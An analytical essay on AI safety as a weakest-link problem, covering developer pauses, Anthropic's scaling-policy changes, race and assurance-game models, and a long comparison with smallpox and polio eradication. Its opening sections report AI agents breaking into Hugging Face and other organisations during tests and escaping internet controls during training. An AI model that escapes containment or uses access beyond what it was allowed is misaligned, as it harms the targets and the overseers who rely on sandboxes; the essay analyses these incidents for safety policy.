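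OpenAI could have acted much earlier. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the agent behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before it. The company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

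Other laboratories have had similar failures. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

This gives some support to Barak's side of the argument. Hugging Face stopped an attack by many agents running a model that it couldn't have bought. But the agents were easier opponents than a system trying to cause harm would be. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Defenders who need days to respond can recover from stolen credentials, but they might not recover from an attack that does its worst damage in the first hour. Ajeya Cotra, another of the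 three investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, and thinks that it might be the last one.

The incidents also undermine the idea that a few careful leaders can protect the world from a careless outsider, because the least reliable developer at a given moment may be one of the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best-resourced developers and both employ large safety teams, yet their models broke into other organisations during tests of how dangerous those models were. This doesn't prove that smaller developers are safer, since a company that monitors its agents less closely would detect and report fewer break-ins.

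The other defences also work worst when a leading developer fails. Barak's argument works best against an attacker as weak as North Korea, but the leading developers have the strongest systems and the most chips. An adaptation buffer helps people prepare for a capability that has already appeared at the frontier. Hugging Face had no such warning because the model that attacked it was still unreleased. People at OpenAI were best placed to warn it, but they learned of the break-in after Hugging Face did.

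## Does one developer's restraint achieve anything if others do not join?

A developer that doubts it can control its next system can stop building it. Many people infer from the weakest-link picture that stopping would be pointless or worse, because rivals would carry on and the lead would pass to somebody less careful. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, although Anthropic had once promised to do roughly that.

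### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before it had adequate safeguards.

The third version took effect on February 24, 2026, without that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which parties who would all gain by cooperating each have reason not to. The company reasons that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would decide how fast everyone moved, and the careful ones could no longer do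 useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Under a strict weakest-link rule, the least careful developer determines everyone's safety whether or not a careful one is still building, so a pause by the careful one alone would change nothing. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that such a pause could leave the world less safe. That can be true only if a careful company at the frontier makes other developers safer, for example through research that they adopt or by persuading governments to regulate them.

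How much a developer would have to reduce its rivals' risk to justify staying in the race depends on its own risk. In the earlier example, a developer with a 1 percent risk lowers the total from 10.9 to 10 percent by stopping, provided that its rivals' combined risk stays at 10 percent. The pause backfires only if their combined risk rises above 10.9 percent, which doesn't seem far-fetched. To justify staying, a developer with a 5 percent risk would need to believe that its rivals' risk would otherwise rise above 14.5 percent. The case for staying in the race is therefore stronger for careful developers, but careless ones can make the same case, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart.

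In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, published that February, Shakeel Hashim accepted that Anthropic's logic made sense on its own terms, but objected to the company's claim that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone. He thought "will not" was more accurate. Voluntary pledges were supposed to build political support for governments to impose a minimum standard on every company. That hadn't happened, and Hashim thought the developer ostensibly most committed to safety was now admitting that its own pledges were unreliable too. The blogger thezvi asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

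Kaplan told Transformer that if Anthropic stopped training while others went ahead, it wouldn't have "any real credibility to talk about risks at all". Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and might have spurred people to solve the collective action problem. They don't expect the same reaction when a company publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and deploys its model anyway. They seem to be right about this, at least for a company that pauses while it is still a leader. When a company warns about a product it is selling, people can dismiss the warning as marketing, and some do. A pause is harder to dismiss because it costs the company money. Kaplan's worry becomes more serious as the pause gets longer and the company falls further behind.

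Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In the first version, a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting, and commenters on his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the earlier promises had always depended on what rivals did.

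Karnofsky also argued that the pledge put the company's staff under pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because concluding that it had would require very burdensome safeguards or a pause. Such a pledge can make a developer less honest about the danger the pledge is meant to address.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the standard model of developers who cut corners on safety because their rivals might. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

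A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost balance when

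s = μ/(ne)

and each team chooses full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them and when they dislike each other more. They take more care when differences in capability are large, because a small cut in safety is then less likely to change who wins.

The table gives the chance of a disaster for μ = 1 and e = 0.5, which are illustrative values:

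| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely as more teams compete and, surprisingly, as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety the most, and stronger teams must then guard against being overtaken by it. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows. Disaster is less likely when teams lack this knowledge because none of them knows that the race is close.

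Suppose five teams are racing, no team knows its own capability or any other's, and each has chosen a safety level of 0.4. If one team secretly switches to full safety, its chance of winning drops from 20 percent to 0.2 percent, and the chance of a disaster stays just under 60 percent. People who call a lone pause futile have this result in mind.

But if the team withdraws openly, the others know that only four teams are still racing. Each raises its safety to 0.5, and the chance of a disaster falls to 50 percent, even though no other team has agreed to anything.

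If every team knows the others' capabilities, the effect of withdrawing depends on the team's position. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, because if it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6. If that leader withdraws and the next two teams are 0.05 apart, the new leader chooses 0.1, and the chance of a disaster rises from 40 to 90 percent. If the second team withdraws instead, the leader's lead grows and the race becomes safer, while the fourth team's withdrawal would change nothing.

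So the common inference is right about a developer that has a comfortable lead and drops out altogether. That developer would do more good by staying in the race and using its lead to work on safety. The inference doesn't hold for developers in general.

The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that there is one race with one winner, that the winner's system is the only danger, and that everyone agrees on how much danger each cut in safety adds. The teams can't talk, make agreements or learn from each other's safety research, so the model doesn't include Anthropic's main reason for staying in the race. Knowing rivals' capability does harm in this model, but if the teams could observe each other's precautions, they might be able to make a bargain and check that everyone kept it. Developers' public benchmark scores mostly reveal capability.

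### Would each developer stop if it were sure the others had?

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for unsafe products. These pressures are weaker in AI, where customers can't judge a system's safety and a company can move to another country. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also doubt that an AI race must have an end point. Companies may keep trying to stay ahead, and a latecomer can benefit from the leader's research, so being first may matter less than *Racing to the Precipice* assumes.

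"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" describes companies as cooperating if each keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, even while competing on everything else. It is more likely when companies trust each other, when they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, and when they all lose a lot if no one does. It also helps if a company that cooperates alone loses little, and if one that cheats while the others cooperate gains little.

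The conditions are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose that two developers can each pause or race. Each gets 4 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. The table changes these payoffs one at a time, keeping the earlier changes, and shows how likely a developer must think it is that its rival will pause before pausing is worthwhile:

| Payoffs | Chance needed |
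|---|---|
| As above | No chance is high enough |
| Racing alone is worth 3 instead of 5 | 50% |
| Pausing alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Both racing is worth 0.7 instead of 1 | 17% |
| Both pausing is worth 5 instead of 4 | 9% |

With the original payoffs, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would race even if it were certain the other had paused, so inspections and promises wouldn't be enough to stop it unless cheating also carried a penalty. The first change turns this into an assurance game, in which trusting the other to pause can be enough. Which game real developers are in therefore depends on whether each would stop if it were sure the others had.

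The answer depends partly on how dangerous a developer thinks its own system is. Suppose that winning alone is worth 100 to it, a catastrophe costs it 1,000, and a slower, shared race is worth 20. If its rivals have stopped and its own system has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, then racing on is worth

100 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q

This is more than 20 if q is below about 7 percent. A developer that puts its risk at 10 percent would stop, and one that puts it at 1 percent would carry on. Two companies with identical interests can therefore be in different games because they disagree about the danger. Convincing evidence of danger could do more to persuade the less worried company to stop than any promise from its rivals.

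Anthropic describes itself as being in an assurance game. Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей* quotes it as saying in June 2026 that it would slow down or stop if other leading laboratories did the same and everyone could check. It also said that stopping alone would only change who led the race. But it worried that a cheater could take the lead by secretly training while everyone else paused, and that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. It evidently suspects that some of its rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Digi.no's *KI-gigant ber om KI-pause* reports that Anthropic wanted laboratories in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop at the same time under verifiable rules.

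Statements like these are weak evidence. A company near the front loses less from a general freeze than the companies behind it, and critics have accused Anthropic of trying to slow its competitors through regulation. Also, while nobody else is stopping, a company gives up nothing by offering to stop if everyone else does.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was not necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

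Altman's answer fits an assurance game, though he was promising to admit evaluators, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping. Zuckerberg's answer fits a developer that thinks each company's own caution is enough. Trump's is harder to classify, because a government that fears falling behind China might refuse to slow down in either game. The leading developers probably aren't all in the same game. If even one would keep racing whatever the others did, the others' willingness to stop won't be enough under a strict weakest-link rule.

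### The pauses of 2026

Several companies did stop some of their work that year. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until late that month. In September one of its agents got past internet controls during training, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer. These pauses followed failures, so they are more like fixing a fault than giving up a competitive position for the common good.

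Amodei announced Anthropic's next pause on November 30, in an essay he presented as "Part Two" of the September one (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted this pause, and that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment.

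The clearest benefit was to Anthropic's own safety, and it didn't depend on rivals joining. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't measure how serious the issues were. Better security also makes it less likely that someone will steal the model.

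A lone pause buys the rest of the world less time than it buys the company. The date on which a dangerous capability first appears depends on the fastest developer, so one company's pause can delay it by no more than that company's lead:

| Lead over the next developer | Delay from a six-week pause |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 6 weeks or more | 6 weeks |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness makes a pause a large sacrifice for Anthropic, but it also limits how much time the pause gives everyone else. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and the last ranked first on one index of coding ability. Anthropic's pause may therefore have delayed the frontier very little.

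The delay did show that a leading company can pause before anything goes wrong. Anthropic announced it in the same month as its stock market debut, when its managers had good reason to worry about investors. The Straits Times reports that the shares rose by about 8 percent early that day, though one morning's price has many possible causes. The delay also bears on Hashim's complaint, because Anthropic had said in February that it couldn't make a commitment to restraint that held whatever its rivals did, yet in November it chose some restraint while at least one major rival was speeding ahead. But a six-week delay is much easier for a company to survive than the open-ended pause that the old policy implied.

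One developer's restraint might prompt others to follow, and Amodei wrote on X that he hoped Anthropic's steps would be useful to them. But companies seem much more willing to copy documents and evaluations than delays, and the precedent is for these less demanding measures. After Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund credit these with helping to lay the foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Kaplan had hoped for more, and told Transformer that the treaty or legislation the company wanted "hasn't materialized as of yet".

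Anthropic's rules give a rough idea of how much it will give up if other developers do not. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new frontier model to improve its successors, because he fears that models that help build their replacements could accelerate out of control. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the length he recommends for everyone. He said the voluntary period might grow over time.

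### Promises that depend on other people's promises

The new policy contains some promises that depend on what rivals do and some that don't, and it matters a lot which are which.

A developer can make a safety commitment that applies regardless of what others do, or one that applies only in stated circumstances. Anthropic promises unconditionally to keep at least its existing protections against people who want its models' help with chemical and biological weapons. Its promise to delay applies only if it has built or is about to build a model that could dramatically speed up research in areas such as AI itself or weapons, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

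A matched commitment becomes stricter as others do more. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that the models are safe, Anthropic will meet or exceed their standard, and will delay until it can. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost than the competitor's, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to copy it, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

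The two promises to delay don't cover the most worrying case, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic added that it might consider pausing even when neither promise applied, and the November delay seems to be an example. But rivals can't rely on Anthropic to pause when it hasn't promised to.

The word "all" also makes the matching promise hard to trigger. If five competitors each independently have an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five do is only 33 percent. Requiring every competitor to comply is sensible if one careless rival can cause a catastrophe, but it makes the promise less likely to apply as the number of developers grows.

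Promises to match others also need someone to start. Suppose one developer promises a care level of 3 whatever happens, a second promises to match the first, and a third promises to match the lower of the other two. All three end up at 3. If the first developer instead promises only to match the others, any shared level from 0 to 3 is consistent with all the promises, and all three may stay at 0 while each waits for the others. An unconditional promise can therefore be worth much more than the reduction in the promiser's own risk, provided another developer has promised to match it and can check that it is being kept.

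Anthropic's old policy began with strict safeguards, which the company could loosen if rivals didn't match them. The new one begins with weaker safeguards and requires stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead. The two policies would lead to much the same result if everyone could see what rivals were doing. In practice they can't, so the starting point matters a great deal, and under the new policy a company that can't tell what its rivals are doing stays at the lower level.

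Joint commitments can also make restraint easier by reducing the security each developer needs. For the most powerful systems, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop even the best-equipped attackers, except those bound by a credible industry-wide safety agreement. Developers bound by such an agreement wouldn't need to treat each other as potential thieves. Each developer that joins could therefore remove a threat to the others, but a single well-funded outsider could keep the required level of security high.

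## What does disease eradication teach about goods that every country must help supply?

A single country that still has a disease can also force every other country to keep guarding against it. The United States had its last case of smallpox in 1949, but according to the Carnegie Council's *Smallpox--the Death of a Disease*, American schools went on requiring vaccination until 1972. Officials feared that somebody would bring the virus back from abroad. This happened to Botswana, which got rid of smallpox and then caught it again from South Africa, according to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*.

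In Barrett's *Eradication versus control*, a country controls a disease when its policies push infections below the level that would result if people protected only themselves. It eliminates the disease when it prevents epidemics within its own borders. Eradication means elimination in every country at once, after which people everywhere can stop vaccinating. Eradication fails if the virus still circulates in even one country.

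### Why the least vaccinated country decides the outcome

How many people a country must vaccinate depends on how contagious the disease is. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the average number of people whom one sick person infects where nobody is immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6. If five people in six are immune, each case leads to only one more on average, and an outbreak can't grow. The share of people who must be immune is therefore

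p\* = 1 − 1/R₀

This is 83 percent for polio. For measles, whose R₀ can be more than twice as high, it is above 90 percent.

Let p₁, p₂, … pₙ be the immune shares in n countries. The disease disappears from the world only if

min(p₁, p₂, … pₙ) ≥ p\*

Suppose that ten countries have each vaccinated 95 percent of their people against polio, and an eleventh of the same size has reached 70 percent. The average is 93 percent, which is more than enough to stop polio, but the disease survives in the eleventh country, and vaccinating more people in the other ten would not change that.

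The lowest level of immunity in any country matters because people mostly infect those around them. Barrett notes that if everyone on Earth mixed evenly, every country's immunity would equal the world average, so only the average would count. The same reasoning applies within a country. Some Indian districts reached 90 percent coverage against smallpox in the 1960s and still had outbreaks, because vaccinators had repeatedly missed the same villages, slums and travelling workers.

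Incentives are different when countries control a disease without eradicating it. When one country vaccinates more people, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to vaccinate their own, which invites free riding.

### What the last country gains

Eradication has a different payoff because it permanently ends spending on vaccination. Suppose that 100 identical countries each spend $3 million a year on vaccination and lose $1 million a year to the illness that remains. Each could eliminate the disease within its borders with a single large campaign. At Barrett's discount rate of 3 percent, $1 million a year forever is worth about $33 million today. This table shows how much the campaign would save one country, depending on what the others do.

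| The other 99 countries | Yearly cost without the campaign | Yearly cost after it | Value of the saving today |
|---|---|---|---|
| All still have the disease | $4 million | $3 million | $33 million |
| All have eliminated it | $2 million | Nothing | $67 million |

A country that eliminates the disease alone must keep vaccinating in case it returns, so it saves only the cost of the illness. Once every other country has eliminated the disease, the same campaign also lets the country stop vaccinating. The campaign is then worth much more, even though the country is already better off because it no longer imports cases. If all 100 countries act together, each goes from paying $4 million a year to paying nothing, a saving worth $133 million.

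What happens next depends on the price of the campaign:

| Price per country | What each country does | What the world needs |
|---|---|---|
| Under $33 million | Eliminates the disease whatever the others do | Nothing |
| $33 million to $67 million | Eliminates it if sure that all the others will | Coordination |
| $67 million to $133 million | Refuses, though all would gain if all did it | Enforcement or payment |
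| Over $133 million | Refuses, and is right to | Control instead of eradication |

These four rows match the four situations in Barrett's analysis. With a price between $33 million and $67 million, the countries are in an assurance game, and a credible promise from each is enough. With a price between $67 million and $133 million, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Hirshleifer's hope that nobody would free-ride on a weakest-link good fails there, because the last country counts only its own saving. At a price of $100 million, the last country would gain only $67 million, so it refuses, and the other 99 must go on vaccinating.

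No international body can compel a country to help eradicate a disease. The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) lets it adopt regulations against the spread of disease but doesn't let it punish states that ignore them. In 2004 Barrett wrote that WHO had used this power only twice. For polio, its staff had begun publicly naming the countries and provinces that were falling behind.

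But the other countries can pay. In the example, each of the other 99 would save $100 million in today's money by ending vaccination. The last country needs only $33 million more to break even, so any one of the 99 could pay that alone and come out $67 million ahead.

Barrett also concludes from the size of this "dividend" that if a country could eradicate a disease with slightly more effort, it never makes sense to stop just short and pay for very strict control forever. Diseases that rich countries have already eliminated at home are therefore good candidates for eradication, since those countries are paying for strict control and would gain a lot by ending it.

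### The campaign against smallpox

Smallpox killed nearly a third of the people who caught its major form. In 1966 it caused 10 to 15 million cases and 1.5 to 2 million deaths, almost all in poorer countries.

The benefits of eradicating smallpox far exceeded the costs, though the ratio depends on what one counts. Barrett puts the benefit to the world at about $1.35 billion a year, and international contributions to the eradication effort at about $100 million in total. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio of benefits to costs is about 450 to 1. Countries that still had the disease spent another $200 million, which lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1 if included. Barrett's earlier *Global Disease Eradication* gives a ratio of 90 to 1.

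Eradicating smallpox was also worthwhile for individual countries. The United States saved about $150 million a year, mainly because it could stop vaccinating. Those savings had a present value of about $5 billion at the time, so the country could have paid the entire international bill and received fifty times its outlay. India gained about as much, mostly from avoiding illness, and its extra costs were only about $17 million. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that neither the campaign nor its financing should have been vulnerable to free riding, yet he writes that the effort "very nearly failed".

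The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* describes the campaign's slow start. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a ten-year worldwide campaign in 1958, and WHO's member states adopted it the following year but gave it hardly any money. WHO estimated that vaccinating everyone at risk would cost about $98 million, but it spent around half a million dollars a year in the early 1960s. For several years, its headquarters had only one medical officer and one secretary working on smallpox full-time. American support came in 1965, partly by luck, because President Lyndon Johnson was looking for a project to mark International Cooperation Year.

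In 1966 WHO's members approved, by a margin of two votes, a budget of $2.4 million for an intensified smallpox programme, or roughly $50,000 for each country that needed help. During the programme's first seven years, donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett quotes its leader, D. A. Henderson, as saying that it succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins". The United States gave more than any other country, but the campaign met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, contributed.

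Barrett offers two explanations for the shortage. The United States may have held back because it hoped other countries would contribute and thought they should. The savings were also spread thinly over each country's population, so nobody lobbied hard for eradication, though nobody opposed it. In Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, David Leon asks how much harder cooperation must be when countries' interests are less aligned than they were on smallpox.

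### Searching for cases instead of vaccinating everyone

The early plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the people in affected countries. WHO judged progress largely by the number of vaccinations, which led to many useless ones. Indian vaccinators met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly, and missed children who weren't in school. Health services were reporting only about 1 case in 100, so officials couldn't tell which places were failing.

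The intensified smallpox programme began in January 1967 and relied increasingly on surveillance and containment. Teams looked for cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated everyone nearby. Foege (2011), who helped develop this approach in Africa, opens his memoir by comparing it to firefighters aiming their water at the burning house instead of the neighbours' houses. In western and central Africa, where teams detected and contained outbreaks quickly, 17 of 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years.

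Smallpox was unusually easy to fight this way. Its rash was easy to recognise, it had no animal hosts, and patients were usually too ill to move about by the time they could infect others. The vaccine survived without refrigeration. A new two-pronged needle cost half a cent and let each vial vaccinate four times as many people, and a villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

The campaign still had serious setbacks. Refugees from the war of independence carried smallpox back into Bangladesh in 1972, and the virus spread from Ethiopia to Somalia just as health workers had nearly eliminated it there. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. After two years of searching for other cases, WHO's members declared in May 1980 that smallpox was gone.

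### The virus that stayed in the laboratory

The last person to die of smallpox, Janet Parker, caught it in England after natural transmission had ended. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham and worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died the following month. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, though investigators never established for certain how it reached her. The year before her death, WHO had refused to make the laboratory an official smallpox centre, partly because of safety concerns.

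Most laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Two official stocks remain, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk in Russia, and WHO's members have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy them. In 2014 workers clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, two of which contained live virus. Even if every vial were destroyed, someone might be able to recreate the virus. Canadian scientists announced in 2017 that they had assembled horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail.

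People have eradicated only one other disease, rinderpest, a viral plague of cattle. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* describes the global programme that began in 1994 and aimed to stop the virus circulating by 2010. The world's governments declared it gone in 2011. Earlier campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed.

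### Polio and the last few places

Polio shows how much harder the last cases can be to eliminate. When WHO's members resolved to eradicate it in 1988, the virus was paralysing about a thousand children a day. By 2003 it was paralysing fewer than four a day and was endemic in only six countries, meaning that it circulated there without being reintroduced from abroad.

That year leaders in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, stopped polio vaccinations, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility. The European Union then declined to pay for Nigeria's national campaign because it thought the money would be wasted. Withholding money is sensible when a weakest-link good seems about to fail, but it makes failure more likely, as the students' pessimism did in the laboratory groups. The virus spread through Nigeria to ten other African countries, and then to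 Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. By then the worldwide campaign had spent more than $3 billion. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004, after its leaders agreed to use vaccine made in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country.

Nigeria's federal government had wanted to vaccinate throughout. So the weakest link may be one part of a country, and an agreement between national governments may not reach it.

Only Afghanistan and Pakistan still have endemic wild polio. Their recent case counts are:

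| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 99 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 52 |
| 2026 | 42 by late October | 11 by December 1 | At least 53 |

Afghanistan's polio cases have doubled since 2025, and people disagree about why. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) points to the Taliban's September 2024 ban on house-to-house vaccination, which left families to bring their children to mosques and other sites. Afghan health officials blame refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Returning refugees could have brought the virus, but Pakistan's own cases fell by about two thirds over the same period. The ban seems likely to matter more, because it would let the virus spread regardless of its origin. Memish and Ahmed (2026), in *To end polio, we must reach children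 still being missed*, describe a father who travelled for an hour to have his son vaccinated in Kandahar, and note that other families can't make such a journey.

In Pakistan, the government wants to vaccinate, but armed groups try to stop it. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) lists attacks on three consecutive days in November, in which gunmen kidnapped four polio workers, killed two police officers on their way to guard a team, and kidnapped a supervisor. According to Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026), militants claim, as Kano's leaders did, that the vaccine is meant to sterilise Muslims. Pakistan planned to send more than 400,000 workers door to door in mid-December, at the same time as a campaign in Afghanistan. The timing matters because the virus crosses the border in both directions.

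### When the remedy causes outbreaks

The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that vaccinated children can pass on, which helps to immunise other children. But where few people are immune, the virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. These vaccine-derived viruses now cause outbreaks in countries that have no wild polio. WHO's African region was certified free of native wild polio in 2020, but Ake (2026) reports in *World Polio Day* that the Democratic Republic of the Congo still lacks money for the vaccination rounds it needs against a vaccine-derived type 2 outbreak.

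The outbreaks also threaten the savings from eradication. In 2004 Barrett estimated that the world would save $1.5 billion a year after polio eradication, including about $230 million for the United States, but only if countries could stop vaccinating. If they stop using the oral vaccine too early, any surviving vaccine virus will have a growing number of children without immunity to infect. If rich countries go on using the injected vaccine, which contains only killed virus, they won't save the money.

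The polio campaign was due to finish in about 2005. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) gives new targets of 2027 for wild polio and 2029 for type 2 vaccine-derived polio. Meanwhile, The National's *Polio funding cuts and war threaten 40-year effort to wipe out disease* (2025) reports a 30 percent cut in the global programme's funding for 2026 and a shortfall of $1.7 billion up to 2029. Levin's *World Polio Day* (2026) reports that the British government has also decided to end its direct funding.

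On Barrett's old figures, the United States could finish eradication by itself, contrary to Memish and Ahmed's claim that "no single donor can finish the job alone". Its savings would be worth about $7.7 billion, more than four times the shortfall. This assumes that the campaign's problem is money and that vaccination could really end. Neither is certain, and a donor who doubts either has a reason other than free riding to hold back.

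### What carries over to AI

India tried to eliminate smallpox alone in the 1960s and failed because it lacked the managers and methods, though it had a strong motive to succeed. A developer or government that is careless about AI may also be willing to do better but lack the means. Z.ai delayed its GLM-5.3 model to strengthen its controls, and testers still got past them most of the time. Such a company might accept better safeguards if offered them. Similarly, a country may host a large data centre but have no one who can evaluate the models running there.

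Paying for a weaker developer's safety could be an excellent use of a careful developer's money. In the earlier group of nine careful developers and one careless one, a careful developer would lower the total risk about eleven times as much by helping the careless one go from a 10 percent risk to 9 percent as by eliminating its own risk. But the careless developer must want the help, and any tools it receives must not make its models more dangerous. The 5 to 15 developers close to the frontier are mostly rich, so lack of money is a poor explanation for carelessness at many of them. The comparison with India fits governments and smaller companies better.

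Smallpox eradication didn't get enough money on time, even though it returned 450 to 1 and had no organised opposition. Work on AI safety has less certain returns and well-funded opponents, so its supporters can't expect governments to pay for it just because the benefits exceed the costs.

Eradication campaigns succeeded where infections were easy to detect. Smallpox caused a visible rash, but most polio infections cause no paralysis, so the virus can spread for years before anyone notices. In 2004 Sudan discovered that wild polio had been circulating there for more than three years, although its surveillance had met the usual standards. A secret AI training run would also be hard to detect, so inspectors would have to look for indirect signs, such as chip purchases and electricity use, much as health workers test sewage for polio.

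Inspectors also need the trust of the people they inspect. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden, and militants later cited it when they banned polio vaccinators from their areas. If governments used AI inspections to steal designs or choose military targets, other states would have a good excuse to refuse inspections.

The death in Birmingham and the break-ins of July 2026 both came out of research. The virus escaped from scientists who were studying it, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability. Safety research that needs dangerous material therefore has to count as one of the links.

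### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that each country that eliminates a disease makes it easier to persuade the last country to follow, while each AI developer that stops may make it harder to persuade the last developer. In the eradication example, a country's gain from eliminating the disease doubles once all the others have done so. In the race between two developers, the reward for continuing rises from 1 to 5 when the rival pauses. Pausing has this effect only as long as the remaining developers think their systems are safe enough to be worth building.

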